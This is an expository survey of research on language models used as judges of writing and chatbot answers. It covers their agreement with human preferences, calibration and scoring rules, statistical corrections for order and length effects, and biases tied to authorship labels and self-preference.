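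Low scores had at least two causes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did well on the pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, but on 62% of pairs its choice depended on the order. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its choice when the order changed, but its consistent choices matched the label only 57% of the time. Removing the order effect would probably help DeepSeek but not Kimi. Giving the judges a written list of criteria made almost no difference on average (57.8% with the list and 57.7% without it).

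The newest results are a little higher, though on different pairs. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested six published reward models, which scored 57% to 70% on LitBench and 53% to 59% on WQ-Arena, a set of writing-quality comparisons. Their own method, which trains a Gemma model partly on people's written critiques, scored 69.6% on LitBench and 65.2% on WQ-Arena. That model already scored 67.0% on LitBench before this training. These were mostly small open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

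Two smaller studies suggest that models find creative quality harder to judge than more concrete questions about a text. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a judge model with human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. With ties allowed, they agreed on which text followed its instructions better in 63% of pairs, but on which was better creative writing in only 40%. The kappas, weighted by the size of the disagreement, were 0.54 and 0.08. The model gave the same verdict on creative quality 83% of the time when the order of the texts was changed, so inconsistency alone doesn't explain the low agreement. However, each pair had only one reviewer, so the low agreement could partly reflect that reviewer's taste. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.01 between models'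 and people's scores for how surprising human-written stories were.

### Surface features, noisy labels or different cultures

*Beyond Correctness* attributes the low scores to models relying on superficial features of each genre instead of judging quality. Noisy labels or cultural differences could also produce low scores. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors.

Random mistakes in the labels would pull every judge's score towards 50% and limit how high the best score could be. If RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's 81.8% on the same labels is sound, these mistakes can't be the main reason why most models score below 65% in English. They also can't push a judge far below 50%, yet averages of the 14 judge models' published scores, for the five genres with the most pairs, show scores that low.

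| Genre | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 62% | 46% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 38% |
| Non-fiction | 56% | 61% |
| Fiction | 53% | 66% |
| Humour | 49% | 45% |

All 14 judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing. They must have shared a preference that the annotators lacked, or even one opposed to the annotators' own.

In the table, the judges did better in Chinese than in English on fiction and non-fiction, which doesn't fit a general bias towards English-speaking culture. Doubao-1.5-Pro, from a Chinese company, shows the same pattern. It scored 75% in English and 48% in Chinese on promotional writing, but 71% in English and 80% in Chinese on fiction. Culture may still matter within a genre, since Chinese readers may want different things from an advertisement. But the English and Chinese halves of the benchmark also had different prompts, texts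 and annotators, and any of these could explain the differences in scores.

Separating the explanations would take new judgements of the same texts. If fresh annotators often rejected the labels, and judges did much better on the pairs whose labels they confirmed, noise would be the likely cause. To test the effect of culture, Chinese and English-speaking readers would need to judge the same pairs in careful translation. A judge that matched only one group well would have learned that culture's taste. To test surface features, researchers could change only one feature of a text, for example by adding headings or stock phrases. If this changed the judges' verdicts but not those of either group of readers, the explanation in *Beyond Correctness* would be right.

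Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, come closest to testing the surface-feature explanation, though they used models trained on readers' votes instead of ready-made judges. The models predicted which stories on a Reddit writing forum had received more upvotes. A model's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model trained on the stories themselves scored 0.79. When the researchers removed the influence of about 70 features unrelated to quality, its score fell towards 0.73, so those features accounted for roughly a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

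They also built a model that was given only scores on criteria that can be put into words, such as whether the rhythm holds when the story is read aloud. With 144 criteria it reached 0.665, and they estimate that more criteria would hardly improve it. This suggests that judge models may also do poorly because they apply sensible criteria to votes that partly depend on something the criteria leave out. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that written criteria did not help.

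Written criteria captured only 57% of what the full model could predict about crowd votes on stories, but all of what it could predict about experts' lists of the best stories. The criteria may have done better on the experts' lists because editors and prize juries have to explain their choices to one another.

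## Studies of whether a model's confidence matches the share of people who agree

To test whether a judge model can predict how readers split, researchers need to get a probability from the model and decide what it should predict. The model can predict either the chance that its pick matches one person's label or the share of people in a stated population who prefer each option.

For a single pair, the chance that a randomly chosen reader agrees with the model's pick equals the share of people who prefer it. Across many pairs, a judge's confidence can match the average rate of agreement without matching the share on each pair. Suppose a judge assigns A a 70% chance of being preferred on each of 100 pairs, researchers collect one vote per pair, and 70 of the votes are for A. Readers may split 70 to 30 on every pair, in which case the judge is right about all of them. Or they may unanimously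 prefer A on 70 pairs and B on the other 30, in which case the judge is wrong about the share on every pair. The judge is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and one vote per pair can't distinguish them.

### Three ways to score a probability

Researchers calculate expected calibration error by grouping predictions with similar stated probabilities, such as all those between 60% and 70%. For each group, they compare the average stated probability with how often the predictions came true. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

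The Brier score treats each prediction separately. Let q be the stated probability that a person prefers A, and let y be 1 if the person does and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of (q − y)². Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a judge gave the person's actual choice a 1% chance, that prediction adds 4.6 to the log loss total but 0.98 to the Brier total. Lower is better for all three measures.

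If the true preference share is p, the expected Brier score for a pair is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the judge's error in estimating the share of people who agree. The second part comes from disagreement among people, so a judge that gives everyone the same answer cannot remove it.

Take three pairs on which 90%, 70% and 55% of people prefer A.

| Judge's probabilities for A | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
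|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 99% | 27 points | 0.278 | 1.312 |
| 90%, 70%, 55% | 0 | 0.183 | 0.541 |
| 71.7%, 71.7%, 71.7% | 0 | 0.203 | 0.596 |

All three judges pick A every time, so their raw agreement is the same. The first picks the majority's choice for every pair, but its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by giving every pair 50%. The third has no calibration error because it gives every pair 71.7%, the average share, but this doesn't distinguish nearly unanimous pairs from nearly even ones. A low calibration error is therefore of little use without a Brier score or log loss.

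The choice of label can reverse the ranking of the judges. Many datasets keep only the majority verdict, which is A for all three pairs. Against those labels, the judge that always gives 99% has a better Brier score (0.0001) than the judge that gives the true shares (0.101), because majority labels reward high confidence in the majority verdict even when people disagree.

### How many ratings a share takes

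Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, give the variance of an estimated share as p(1 − p)/m, where m is the number of independent ratings. For a pair with a true share of 70%, that works out as follows.

| Ratings per pair | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 points | 28 points |
| 25 | 9 points | 18 points |
| 81 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 323 | 2.5 points | 5 points |

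By this standard, the seven-to-three vote for the story opening with the clock is weak evidence of what readers in general prefer. A 95% confidence interval suited to small samples puts the share who prefer it between 40% and 89%, so most readers might prefer the other opening.

Checking a judge over many pairs takes far fewer ratings of each. With one vote on each of 323 pairs to which a judge assigns 70% confidence, researchers can check to within about 5 points whether people agree with the judge 70% of the time on average. With two votes per pair, from different people, they can also estimate how far the judge's confidence is from the true shares. If a share p of people prefer one item in a pair, two people disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate equals the part of the Brier score that even a perfect judge would have. In the three-pair example, two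 people would disagree 36.5% of the time. Subtracting half of that from the first judge's 0.278 leaves 0.095, whose square root gives a typical error of 31 points.

### Asking for a probability or reading it off

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can ask a judge model to state a probability, or they can read the probabilities it gave to the tokens "A" and "B" as its verdict. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of chatbot answers.

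| Range of the probability for A | Stated, average | A won | Token, average | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The average gap over the five ranges is 12 points for stated probabilities and 27 for token probabilities. This average counts each range equally, whereas expected calibration error weights each range by the number of pairs in it. Most token probabilities were above 80% or below 20%, where the gaps were 37 and 29 points, so weighting would probably increase their average gap.

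Stated probabilities were better but still poor. In the three middle ranges they barely predicted the winner, since A won 41%, 53% and 46% of the time as the judge's average stated probability rose from 29% to 69%. Landesberg took the winners from quality scores stored with the dataset and describes those scores as proxies for true quality, so the result may not carry over to people's votes.

Judge models are overconfident partly because a token probability measures how likely the model is to give that verdict if asked again. The tests on MT-Bench showed that judge models repeat their verdicts very reliably, including on pairs that divide people.

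Scoring each answer several times can still be more useful than scoring it once. Landesberg's judge scored four candidate answers to each of 500 prompts, and two or more answers tied for first place on 99% of the prompts. Averaging five scores per answer cut those ties to 29% and raised the judge's accuracy at finding the best answer from 48.4% to 51.4%. This gain amounts to 15 prompts and took five times as many scores, although rescoring only the two leading answers when they were close gave most of the gain with about eight scores per prompt instead of 20.

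### Training a judge on preference shares

Li and colleagues trained two small models to predict preference shares and compared them with untrained versions on a test set of 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. The table gives the typical error, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the share of votes.

| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
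|---|---|---|
| Stated at once | 35 points | 43 points |
| Stated after reasoning | 33 points | 40 points |
| Token probabilities | 34 points | 42 points |
| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 35 points | 43 points |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 29 points | 34 points |
| Trained on 5,000 pairs, ten votes each | 31 points | 32 points |
| Trained on 50,000 pairs, one vote each | 28 points | 30 points |

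The first four methods differ by only about three points, so the way of extracting confidence mattered less here than in Landesberg's comparison. Sampling 30 verdicts did no better than the other methods, and hardly better than sampling ten.

The two kinds of training used the same number of votes. In the first, the model learned to write the share directly, for example 70% for a pair with seven votes out of ten. In the second, each pair had a single vote, and the model learned by reinforcement:

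1. The model reads a pair and writes 32 responses, each ending in a probability q.
2. Each response earns a reward of 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 or 0 depending on the vote. A response without a readable probability earns nothing.
3. Training makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

The model is never shown a preference share, but it gets the highest average reward by predicting that share. On a pair that splits voters 70 to 30, predicting 70% gets an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for predicting 99% and 0.75 for predicting 50%. Li and colleagues think single votes worked better because they allowed ten times as many different pairs. A reward based on log loss is also highest on average when the model predicts the share, but it did worse in practice, perhaps because its heavy penalties made training unstable.

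The main weakness is that a model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, cast the votes instead of people. Li and colleagues had it play characters such as a safety advocate, an arts critic and, most often, an everyday user, so the trained judges learned from one model's simulation of how people disagree. The method is cheap because it needs no human voters, but its shares may be quite different from those of any real group.

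Li and colleagues ran two tests against human labels, but neither measured the share of people who agreed on each pair. The first used PandaLM, a set of 1,000 pairs labelled by three human annotators. The best-calibrated Gemma judge matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. On a second measure, which gives ties as much weight as wins, they scored almost the same, at 0.622 and 0.618. There is no result for Gemma before training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. In the other test, people preferred an older version of Google's Gemma chatbot to a newer one 43% of the time. Trained judges estimated this win rate better than untrained ones, but the closest estimate was 7 points off.

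Li and colleagues calculated calibration error against the majority vote, so a lower error doesn't always mean that a judge's confidence is closer to the share of people who agree. On Gemma, rescaled token probabilities had a slightly lower calibration error than the best trained judge (0.083 against 0.088), but the trained judge was closer to the shares.

### Rescaling on human votes

Rescaling took Gemma most of the way to the trained judge's accuracy with a single fitted number. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, used the same idea with real voters. Eight judge models each compared about 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They marked both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders, and Kargi and Salinas averaged the differences into one gap, s. They turned the gap into a probability with

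P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

and chose the β that best predicted people's votes. For Qwen3-32B, β was 0.50, so a lead of two marks meant a 73% chance that a voter would agree. With β left at 1, the same lead would have meant 88%. Fitting β cut this judge's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03.

After fitting, seven of the eight judges had errors between 0.027 and 0.058. The exception, Qwen3.5-27B, was about 10 points too confident at every level.

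These figures describe the fitted correction rather than the models' unaided confidence, because the judges gave marks and never stated a probability. Even the 0.14 "before" figure depends on the arbitrary choice of β = 1, which has no special meaning on a ten-point scale. When Kargi and Salinas had three of the judges mark out of 100 instead, the best β was about 0.04.

A judge with no skill could also pass this test. If its marks were unrelated to people's votes, the fitted β would be near zero, every probability would be close to 50%, and people would agree with the judge about half the time. People agreed with the judges 53% of the time when the gap in marks was small and 85% of the time when it was above four marks, which is better evidence of skill. The correction cannot add to that skill because it never changes which answer the judge marks higher. Landesberg likewise found that recalibrating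 marks without changing their order had almost no effect on how well a judge selected answers.

Each pair had only one human vote, so the test can compare the probabilities with individual votes but can't check the share of people who would agree on any particular pair. Kargi and Salinas also left out ties, which made up about 40% of human votes. When they counted each tie as half a vote for each side, β fell by nearly half. For Qwen3-32B, a similar fall would lower the probability for a two-mark lead from 73% to about 64%.

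The correction brought the judges' chatbot ratings much closer to people's. Kargi and Salinas used the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. When they treated every verdict as a certain win, the judges' ratings differed from people's by 46 points on average, enough to make an even match look like 57 to 43. With fitted probabilities, the difference was 18 points. The uncorrected judges rated strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low, whereas the win-rate correction for judge errors is meant to fix gaps that are too small. Disagreement among people could explain the exaggerated gaps. If 70% of voters prefer the stronger chatbot's answer on every question, a judge that always picks that answer gives the chatbot a 100% win rate.

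Most of this gain didn't depend on the size of the gap. Giving every winner a flat 75% did as well as the fitted probabilities, reducing the difference to 17.5 points. Kargi and Salinas chose 75% after seeing the results, so a developer would not have known to use it. But the comparison suggests that the main mistake was treating verdicts as certain.

### Bridge: correcting for what models and people value

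One number can make a judge less confident, but it can't correct a judge that values the wrong things. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical model called Bridge that can do both. It assumes that each pair has a hidden score for how strongly people lean towards one answer, and that the judge's score is a distorted version of it:

judge's score = β × people's score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

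Each x is a feature that may differ between the two answers, such as length. Its γ is positive if the judge gives the feature more weight than people do, and negative if the judge gives it less.

The fitting starts with the judge's probability for each possible verdict. Maia Polo and colleagues took these from token probabilities for three OpenAI models, and from 50 sampled verdicts for three open models. They converted the probabilities into a score, which for two verdicts is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 90% becomes 2.2. They then found the values of β and γ that best predicted human labels. The full version adds cut-offs for ties and for ratings with several levels, and uses the probabilities of all the verdicts.

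Suppose β is 2, meaning that the judge reacts twice as strongly as people do. A score of 2.2 then becomes 1.1, and the judge's 90% becomes 75%. Now suppose the favoured answer is also one standard deviation longer. The estimated γ for length was −0.54 for GPT-4.1 on Chatbot Arena, and removing that effect gives (2.2 + 0.54)/2 = 1.37, or about 80%.

Maia Polo and colleagues first tested Bridge without features, using 20 to 320 human labels. It improved on the judges' raw probabilities in accuracy, calibration and log loss, both on Chatbot Arena votes and on BigGen Bench, a set of answers that people rated on five levels. It also clearly beat ordinary logistic regression on BigGen Bench, but the two were about equal on Chatbot Arena. Adding features improved some predictions further, though most of the improvement came without them.

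The features are more useful for showing where models and people differ. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave less credit than people did to longer answers and to more creative or engaging ones, and more credit to bold text. The result on length may be compatible with the 2023 experiment in which judges preferred padded answers, because a judge can like long answers and still like them less than voters do, and padding adds words without adding content. Maia Polo and colleagues didn't alter any answers, so length may also be correlated with something else that voters value. They found no significant differences on technical questions, but splitting the data left fewer questions, which made differences harder to detect.

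### Keeping the weaker judges on a panel

Developers who use several judge models often keep the most accurate and drop the rest. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that this is usually a mistake when the goal is a good probability estimate. Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks with known answers, using half of each benchmark's pairs to estimate each judge's accuracy. Each judge's vote then gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is that accuracy. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one that is right 50% of the time gets zero. One that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other.

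Adding these weights assumes that the judges make independent errors. If five judges with 70% accuracy agree, the sum implies a 98.6% chance that they are right, but if all five make the same mistakes, the chance is still 70%. Li therefore fitted a final curve that adjusts the panel's probabilities to match how often it was right.

After that last step, the full panel of judges had a lower log loss than the best three or the best five on all four benchmarks. The best ten did about as well as the full panel on one benchmark, LLMBar, where two of the added judges were right less than half the time. Before that step, dropping weak judges had looked sensible, since on JudgeBench the best three picked the right answer on 80% of pairs and the full panel of 38 on 74%. Weak judges can help because their disagreement marks difficult pairs. An extra judge can never hurt an ideal forecaster, who could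 ignore it, but a real forecaster must estimate each judge's reliability from limited labels and may get it wrong.

The direction of Li's result is plausible, but the reported sizes are hard to believe. Each wrong pick has a log loss of at least 0.69, so the full panel's average of 0.016 on JudgeBench allows at most about 2% wrong picks. The same panel was wrong on 26% of pairs before the final curve was applied, and that curve was only supposed to correct its confidence. The labels also recorded which answer was correct, not the share of people who preferred it. On six sets of human preferences, Li gave more weight to votes that seemed reliable, for example because the voter spoke good English, but this did not improve predictions.

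Kargi and Salinas tested panels of judges against human votes, though they didn't try dropping the weak judges. When they averaged the fitted probabilities of all eight judges, the resulting ratings differed from people's by 16 Elo points, compared with 18.5 for a typical single judge. Using the panel's majority verdict gave a difference of 56 points, worse than the 48 for one uncorrected judge, probably because a majority is even more consistent than its members and exaggerates the stronger chatbot's lead. Using the share of judges that voted for each answer gave a difference of 44 points. A six-to-two split among the judges is therefore no evidence that people would split 75 to 25.

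All these corrections need human labels or known answers. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a method that needs neither. It gives each judge its own divisor in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/σₖ))

The more closely a judge's probabilities fit the common ranking, the smaller its σₖ and the greater its influence. Qian and colleagues report that this ranks texts better than a plain average of the judges' probabilities. But the method can't learn how confident people would be, because it uses only the judges' probabilities. If all the judges overrate bold text, it will treat their agreement as a sign that they are reliable.

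### When the readers change

A judge that is well calibrated for one group of readers can be poorly calibrated for another. In the study of literary passages, 57% of general readers preferred the AI's writing before it was fine-tuned, compared with 27% of trained readers. A judge that correctly estimated the share of general readers would have been 30 points too high for trained readers.

Kargi and Salinas tested a less extreme change by moving from Chatbot Arena to ComparIA, a French-language voting site with different voters, questions and chatbots. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best β fell from 0.58 to 0.37, so a lead of two marks meant a 68% chance of agreement instead of 76%. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.50 to 0.13, cutting the chance from 73% to 56%. Even after refitting, Qwen's calibration error was 0.10, because the gaps between its marks poorly predicted which verdicts French voters would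 share.

For the five judges other than the Qwen models, keeping the old β hardly affected the chatbots' estimated ratings, which differed from people's by 32.3 Elo points instead of 32.0. But intervals meant to contain 90% of the human ratings contained only 82% on ComparIA and 71% on a newer set of Chatbot Arena votes. Recalculating the intervals' width with human ratings from the new site or period raised both figures to about 94%.

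If a judge predicts each group's share separately, a weighted average of its predictions gives the share for a new mixture of those readers. For an audience made up equally of general and trained readers, the 57% and 27% average to 42%. A judge that learned only the pooled share can't make this adjustment. Rescaling with a positive β can't make it either, because it moves probabilities towards or away from 50% but never across it, and so can't turn 57% into 27%. Bridge could make the adjustment if its features included whatever the trained readers disliked, but fitting those features would require labels from trained readers.

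## Experiments that change only the order, the label or the author

Agreement with readers doesn't show which features of a text a judge model responds to. Researchers can find out by changing one feature that shouldn't matter and keeping everything else the same. If the verdict changes, the feature influenced it. For example, when Baig and colleagues hid the prompts for research proposals, leading models' accuracy on same-prompt pairs rose. Order and authorship labels suit this kind of experiment because researchers can change them without changing the text. Changing the actual author also changes the text, which makes the results much harder to interpret.

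### What swapping two texts reveals

Suppose a judge model compares the two story openings, A with the clock and B with the wave of sadness. It prefers A by 0.8 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it would pick A 69% of the time if order had no effect. But it also favours whichever opening comes first, by 1.5 on the same scale. The table gives its chance of picking A.

| | A shown first | A shown second | Average |
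|---|---|---|---|
| A leads by 0.8, no order effect | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| A leads by 0.8, judge favours the first | 91% | 33% | 62% |
| Equally good, judge favours the first | 82% | 18% | 50% |

When A is shown second, the judge usually picks B, even though it prefers A. Averaging the two orders stops the bias from favouring either opening, so equally good openings come out even. But A's average is 62%, instead of the 69% it would get without the bias, which corresponds to a lead of 0.49 instead of 0.8. The averaged verdicts therefore make the judge seem less able to tell the openings apart than it is.

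*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this loss. Let D be the share of times a judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the share of times it picks the second. On close pairs, leaving order out of the analysis multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by about 1 − D², even after averaging the two orders. In the example, D is 0.64, so the multiplier is about 0.6. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time appears only about 36% as sensitive as it is. This matters when developers give more weight to judges that seem more sensitive. The method of Qian and colleagues, which estimates a separate divisor for each judge, averages both orders first, so it can underrate judges with strong order effects.

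Correcting for an order effect cannot recover all the lost information. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each verdict on a close pair from that 90% judge gives 36% as much statistical information about quality as one from an equally sensitive judge with no order effect. The 90% judge would therefore need nearly three times as many verdicts to be as precise. One judge in the data picked the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and correction can recover little from verdicts like those.

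### Modelling the effect instead of averaging it

OSCAR adds the order effect to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γ(a − b) + β)))

Here a and b are the scores of the first and second answers, γ is the judge's sensitivity, and β is its preference for the first position. The full version also has terms for length and for answers from the judge's own model family. Liu and colleagues fitted it to 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. As a check, they estimated order effects on one set of questions and sensitivities on another. The loss of sensitivity closely followed 1 − D² for the 15 judges where they could calculate it.

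Including answer order cut log loss by 14% to 23% when the researchers predicted the judges' own verdicts on new questions. This is weak evidence about human preferences, because knowing that a judge favours the first answer helps predict that judge's verdicts. The gain on human votes was much smaller. Liu and colleagues scored six chatbots from judges' verdicts alone, rescaled the scores using some of 1,689 human votes on MT-Bench, and predicted the rest. Including order reduced log loss from 0.5687 to 0.5604, a gain of 0.0083 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0140). Assigning 50% to every pair would give a log loss of 0.693, so the order term increased the improvement over guessing by about 7%. Adding length and family terms did not reduce log loss further (0.5606).

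Modelling order also put GPT-4 above Claude-v1 at the top of the ranking, as human voters did. These tests compare OSCAR with a version that ignores order, so they don't show how much OSCAR would gain over simple averaging on human votes.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, separate the order effect in much the same way and then bring in human votes:

1. Estimate each judge's scores for the chatbots, along with its order effect.
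2. Find the ranking scale that the judges have in common.
3. Stretch or shrink that scale to fit a small set of human votes. An adaptive version also lets the votes change the scale itself, which helps when the judges' verdicts are few or misleading.

Liu and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every pair shown in both orders, and tested their method, DIAL, on held-out human votes. When they discarded 95% of the swapped comparisons from five order-sensitive judges, a pooled ranking that ignored order predicted the votes markedly worse, while DIAL stayed stable. They also prove that showing every pair in both orders removes the largest distortion, so developers who already do this have less to gain from DIAL.

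DIAL was most useful when human votes were scarce. On Chatbot Arena, it ranked chatbots well with fewer than 800 votes, when votes alone did not produce a usable ranking in every trial. With more votes, a simpler way of calibrating the judges' common scale raised rank correlation by 0.017 to 0.056 over votes alone and stayed within 0.013 of DIAL. Cai and colleagues plot 95% intervals for averages over up to 50 random splits of the same records, so intervals for new prompts and new voters would probably be wider.

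Even with the order effect removed, a statistical test rejected the judges' common scale as a description of human preferences on non-English prompts in every usable split. A scale refitted to the judges' verdicts on those prompts passed every time.

### The same passage under another name

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells a trivial quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the same plain account in each style. They asked 556 people and 13 models whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version better matched the style. Each person judged five pairs, which had either no labels, correct labels or reversed labels. In a second study, 14 models judged their own and each other's passages, again paired with Queneau's.

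| Share choosing the AI passage | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Bias towards the "human" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The bias is the difference between the two labelled conditions. Based on the published intervals for the shares, the 95% interval for this bias is about 9 to 18 percentage points for people and 30 to 38 for the 13 models. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat repeated answers from the same person or model as independent. Still, all 13 models showed a larger bias than people did.

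The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's fame may have contributed to the bias. The models' bias was about as large when Haverals and Martin used plain "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" labels, or credited "an award-winning AI". They ran these follow-ups only on models, so Queneau's fame may explain more of the bias in people than in models.

In the second study, reversing the labels changed which passage the models chose in 32.5% of 5,846 matched cases, and their reasons changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version when the labels were correct, but called them excessive when the labels were reversed. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show how they made the choice. Even so, a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the label had no influence.

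One exercise bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt uses it nine times. Crediting the attempt to a human raised the share of models' verdicts in its favour from 29% to 64%, while the share among people fell from 39% to 18%. Only 64 people judged this exercise with labels, so the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the false label led people to excuse the mistakes.

### When a model shares people's bias

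Whether a judge model should share people's bias depends on how its verdict will be used. A publisher deciding whether to print "written by AI" on a cover needs to know how readers will respond to the labelled book. For that purpose, an ideal judge would have chosen GPT-4's passages as often as people did, 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with reversed ones. The models chose them 18 percentage points less often than people did when the labels were correct and 3 points more often when they were reversed.

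The organisers of an anonymous competition want a verdict on the text alone, so they would count both people's 13.7-point bias and the models' larger 34.3-point bias as errors. The models in this experiment suit neither the competition, which needs a model that ignores labels, nor the publisher, which needs one with the same bias as people.

Readers may have good reasons to care who wrote something. A memoir of grief means more if its author lived through it, and a judge that ignored this would miss part of what people value. That argument is weaker here because Haverals and Martin asked only which passage better matched a style, and a passage's authorship can't excuse nine uses of a letter that the style bans.

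Even if the models' bias shrank to 13.7 points, their verdicts wouldn't match people's. Labels shifted the models' verdicts most in the Cockney and abusive versions, by 67 points each, while people's largest shifts were about half that size and came in other styles. These figures are rough because few people judged each style. A competition can remove the labels, but that won't help if the judge favours AI-written text for its wording.

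### Stories by people and by models

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, reports a strong bias of this kind. The researchers took 100 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five models write another 100. Readers and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, with authorship hidden.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
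|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People scored the AI stories slightly higher on 10 of the 11 qualities, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The judge scored them significantly higher on all 11, and gave every AI story full marks on six. On novelty, the judge scored the AI stories 0.70 higher and people scored them 0.15 higher, a difference of about three standard errors. On overall creativity, the judge's gap of 0.10 was about the same as people's 0.11, and was significant only because the judge's scores varied so little. Having so many scores at the maximum may also hide larger differences.

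The study calls this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. At most, the judge favoured AI-written text in general, and the stories may also have differed in quality. The human and AI stories answered different prompts, and only the models had instructions to write 200 to 500 words. Each story had about two human ratings. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers who could choose to read in Italian, and Gemini had translated the human stories. Anyone who read those translations was partly judging an AI's wording, which may have narrowed the gap in people's scores.

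### Does a judge favour its own work?

A model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting independent "gold" judgements of quality from the judge's scores for its own work. A judge also makes more mistakes on questions it can't answer itself, and these can look like self-preference. Suppose that, on maths problems it gets wrong, a judge picks its own answer over a correct one 40% of the time. If it also picks another model's wrong answers over the same correct ones 37% of the time, only three percentage points come from the answers being its own.

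*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 16 models on nine datasets. On average, it explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. But the results varied widely. Qwen 2.5 7B's self-preference on reading comprehension disappeared, while Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own weaker answers to open-ended questions by 23 points.

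In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference without writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices without labels. GPT-5.5 scored its own choices 0.86 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). With those two judges included, it was 0.18, although another analysis of all ten found no significant effect. The models judged only ingredients, so the result can't rule out a preference for their own prose.

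Labels still affected scores. A set of choices scored about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model", whoever had made it. In the experiment with Queneau's passages, models marked down work labelled as AI-written, so a model can mark down AI writing in general but favour work it is told is its own.

Whether a judge appears to favour its own answers also depends on the measure used. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, a GPT judge called Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors but gave them lower marks than other judges did. Terra was a strict marker, so its preference for its own answers was visible only in its rankings.

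### What a fair test would need

Comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other models can reveal a preference for its own text, but not a preference for AI text that all the models share. Liu and colleagues prove that if every chatbot and every judge belongs to one of two model families, it's impossible to tell from the verdicts whether the chatbots are equally good or the judges' biases cancel out a real difference. Adding a judge from neither family can solve this. Testing whether models favour AI writing over human writing requires people as the outside judges.

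A better version of the August study would therefore need:

- human and AI stories written to the same prompts, with the same length limits
- enough blind ratings by people to estimate the quality of each story, with people and models reading the same wording
- several judge models, each of which wrote some of the AI stories
- paired comparisons in both orders, so that full marks don't hide differences

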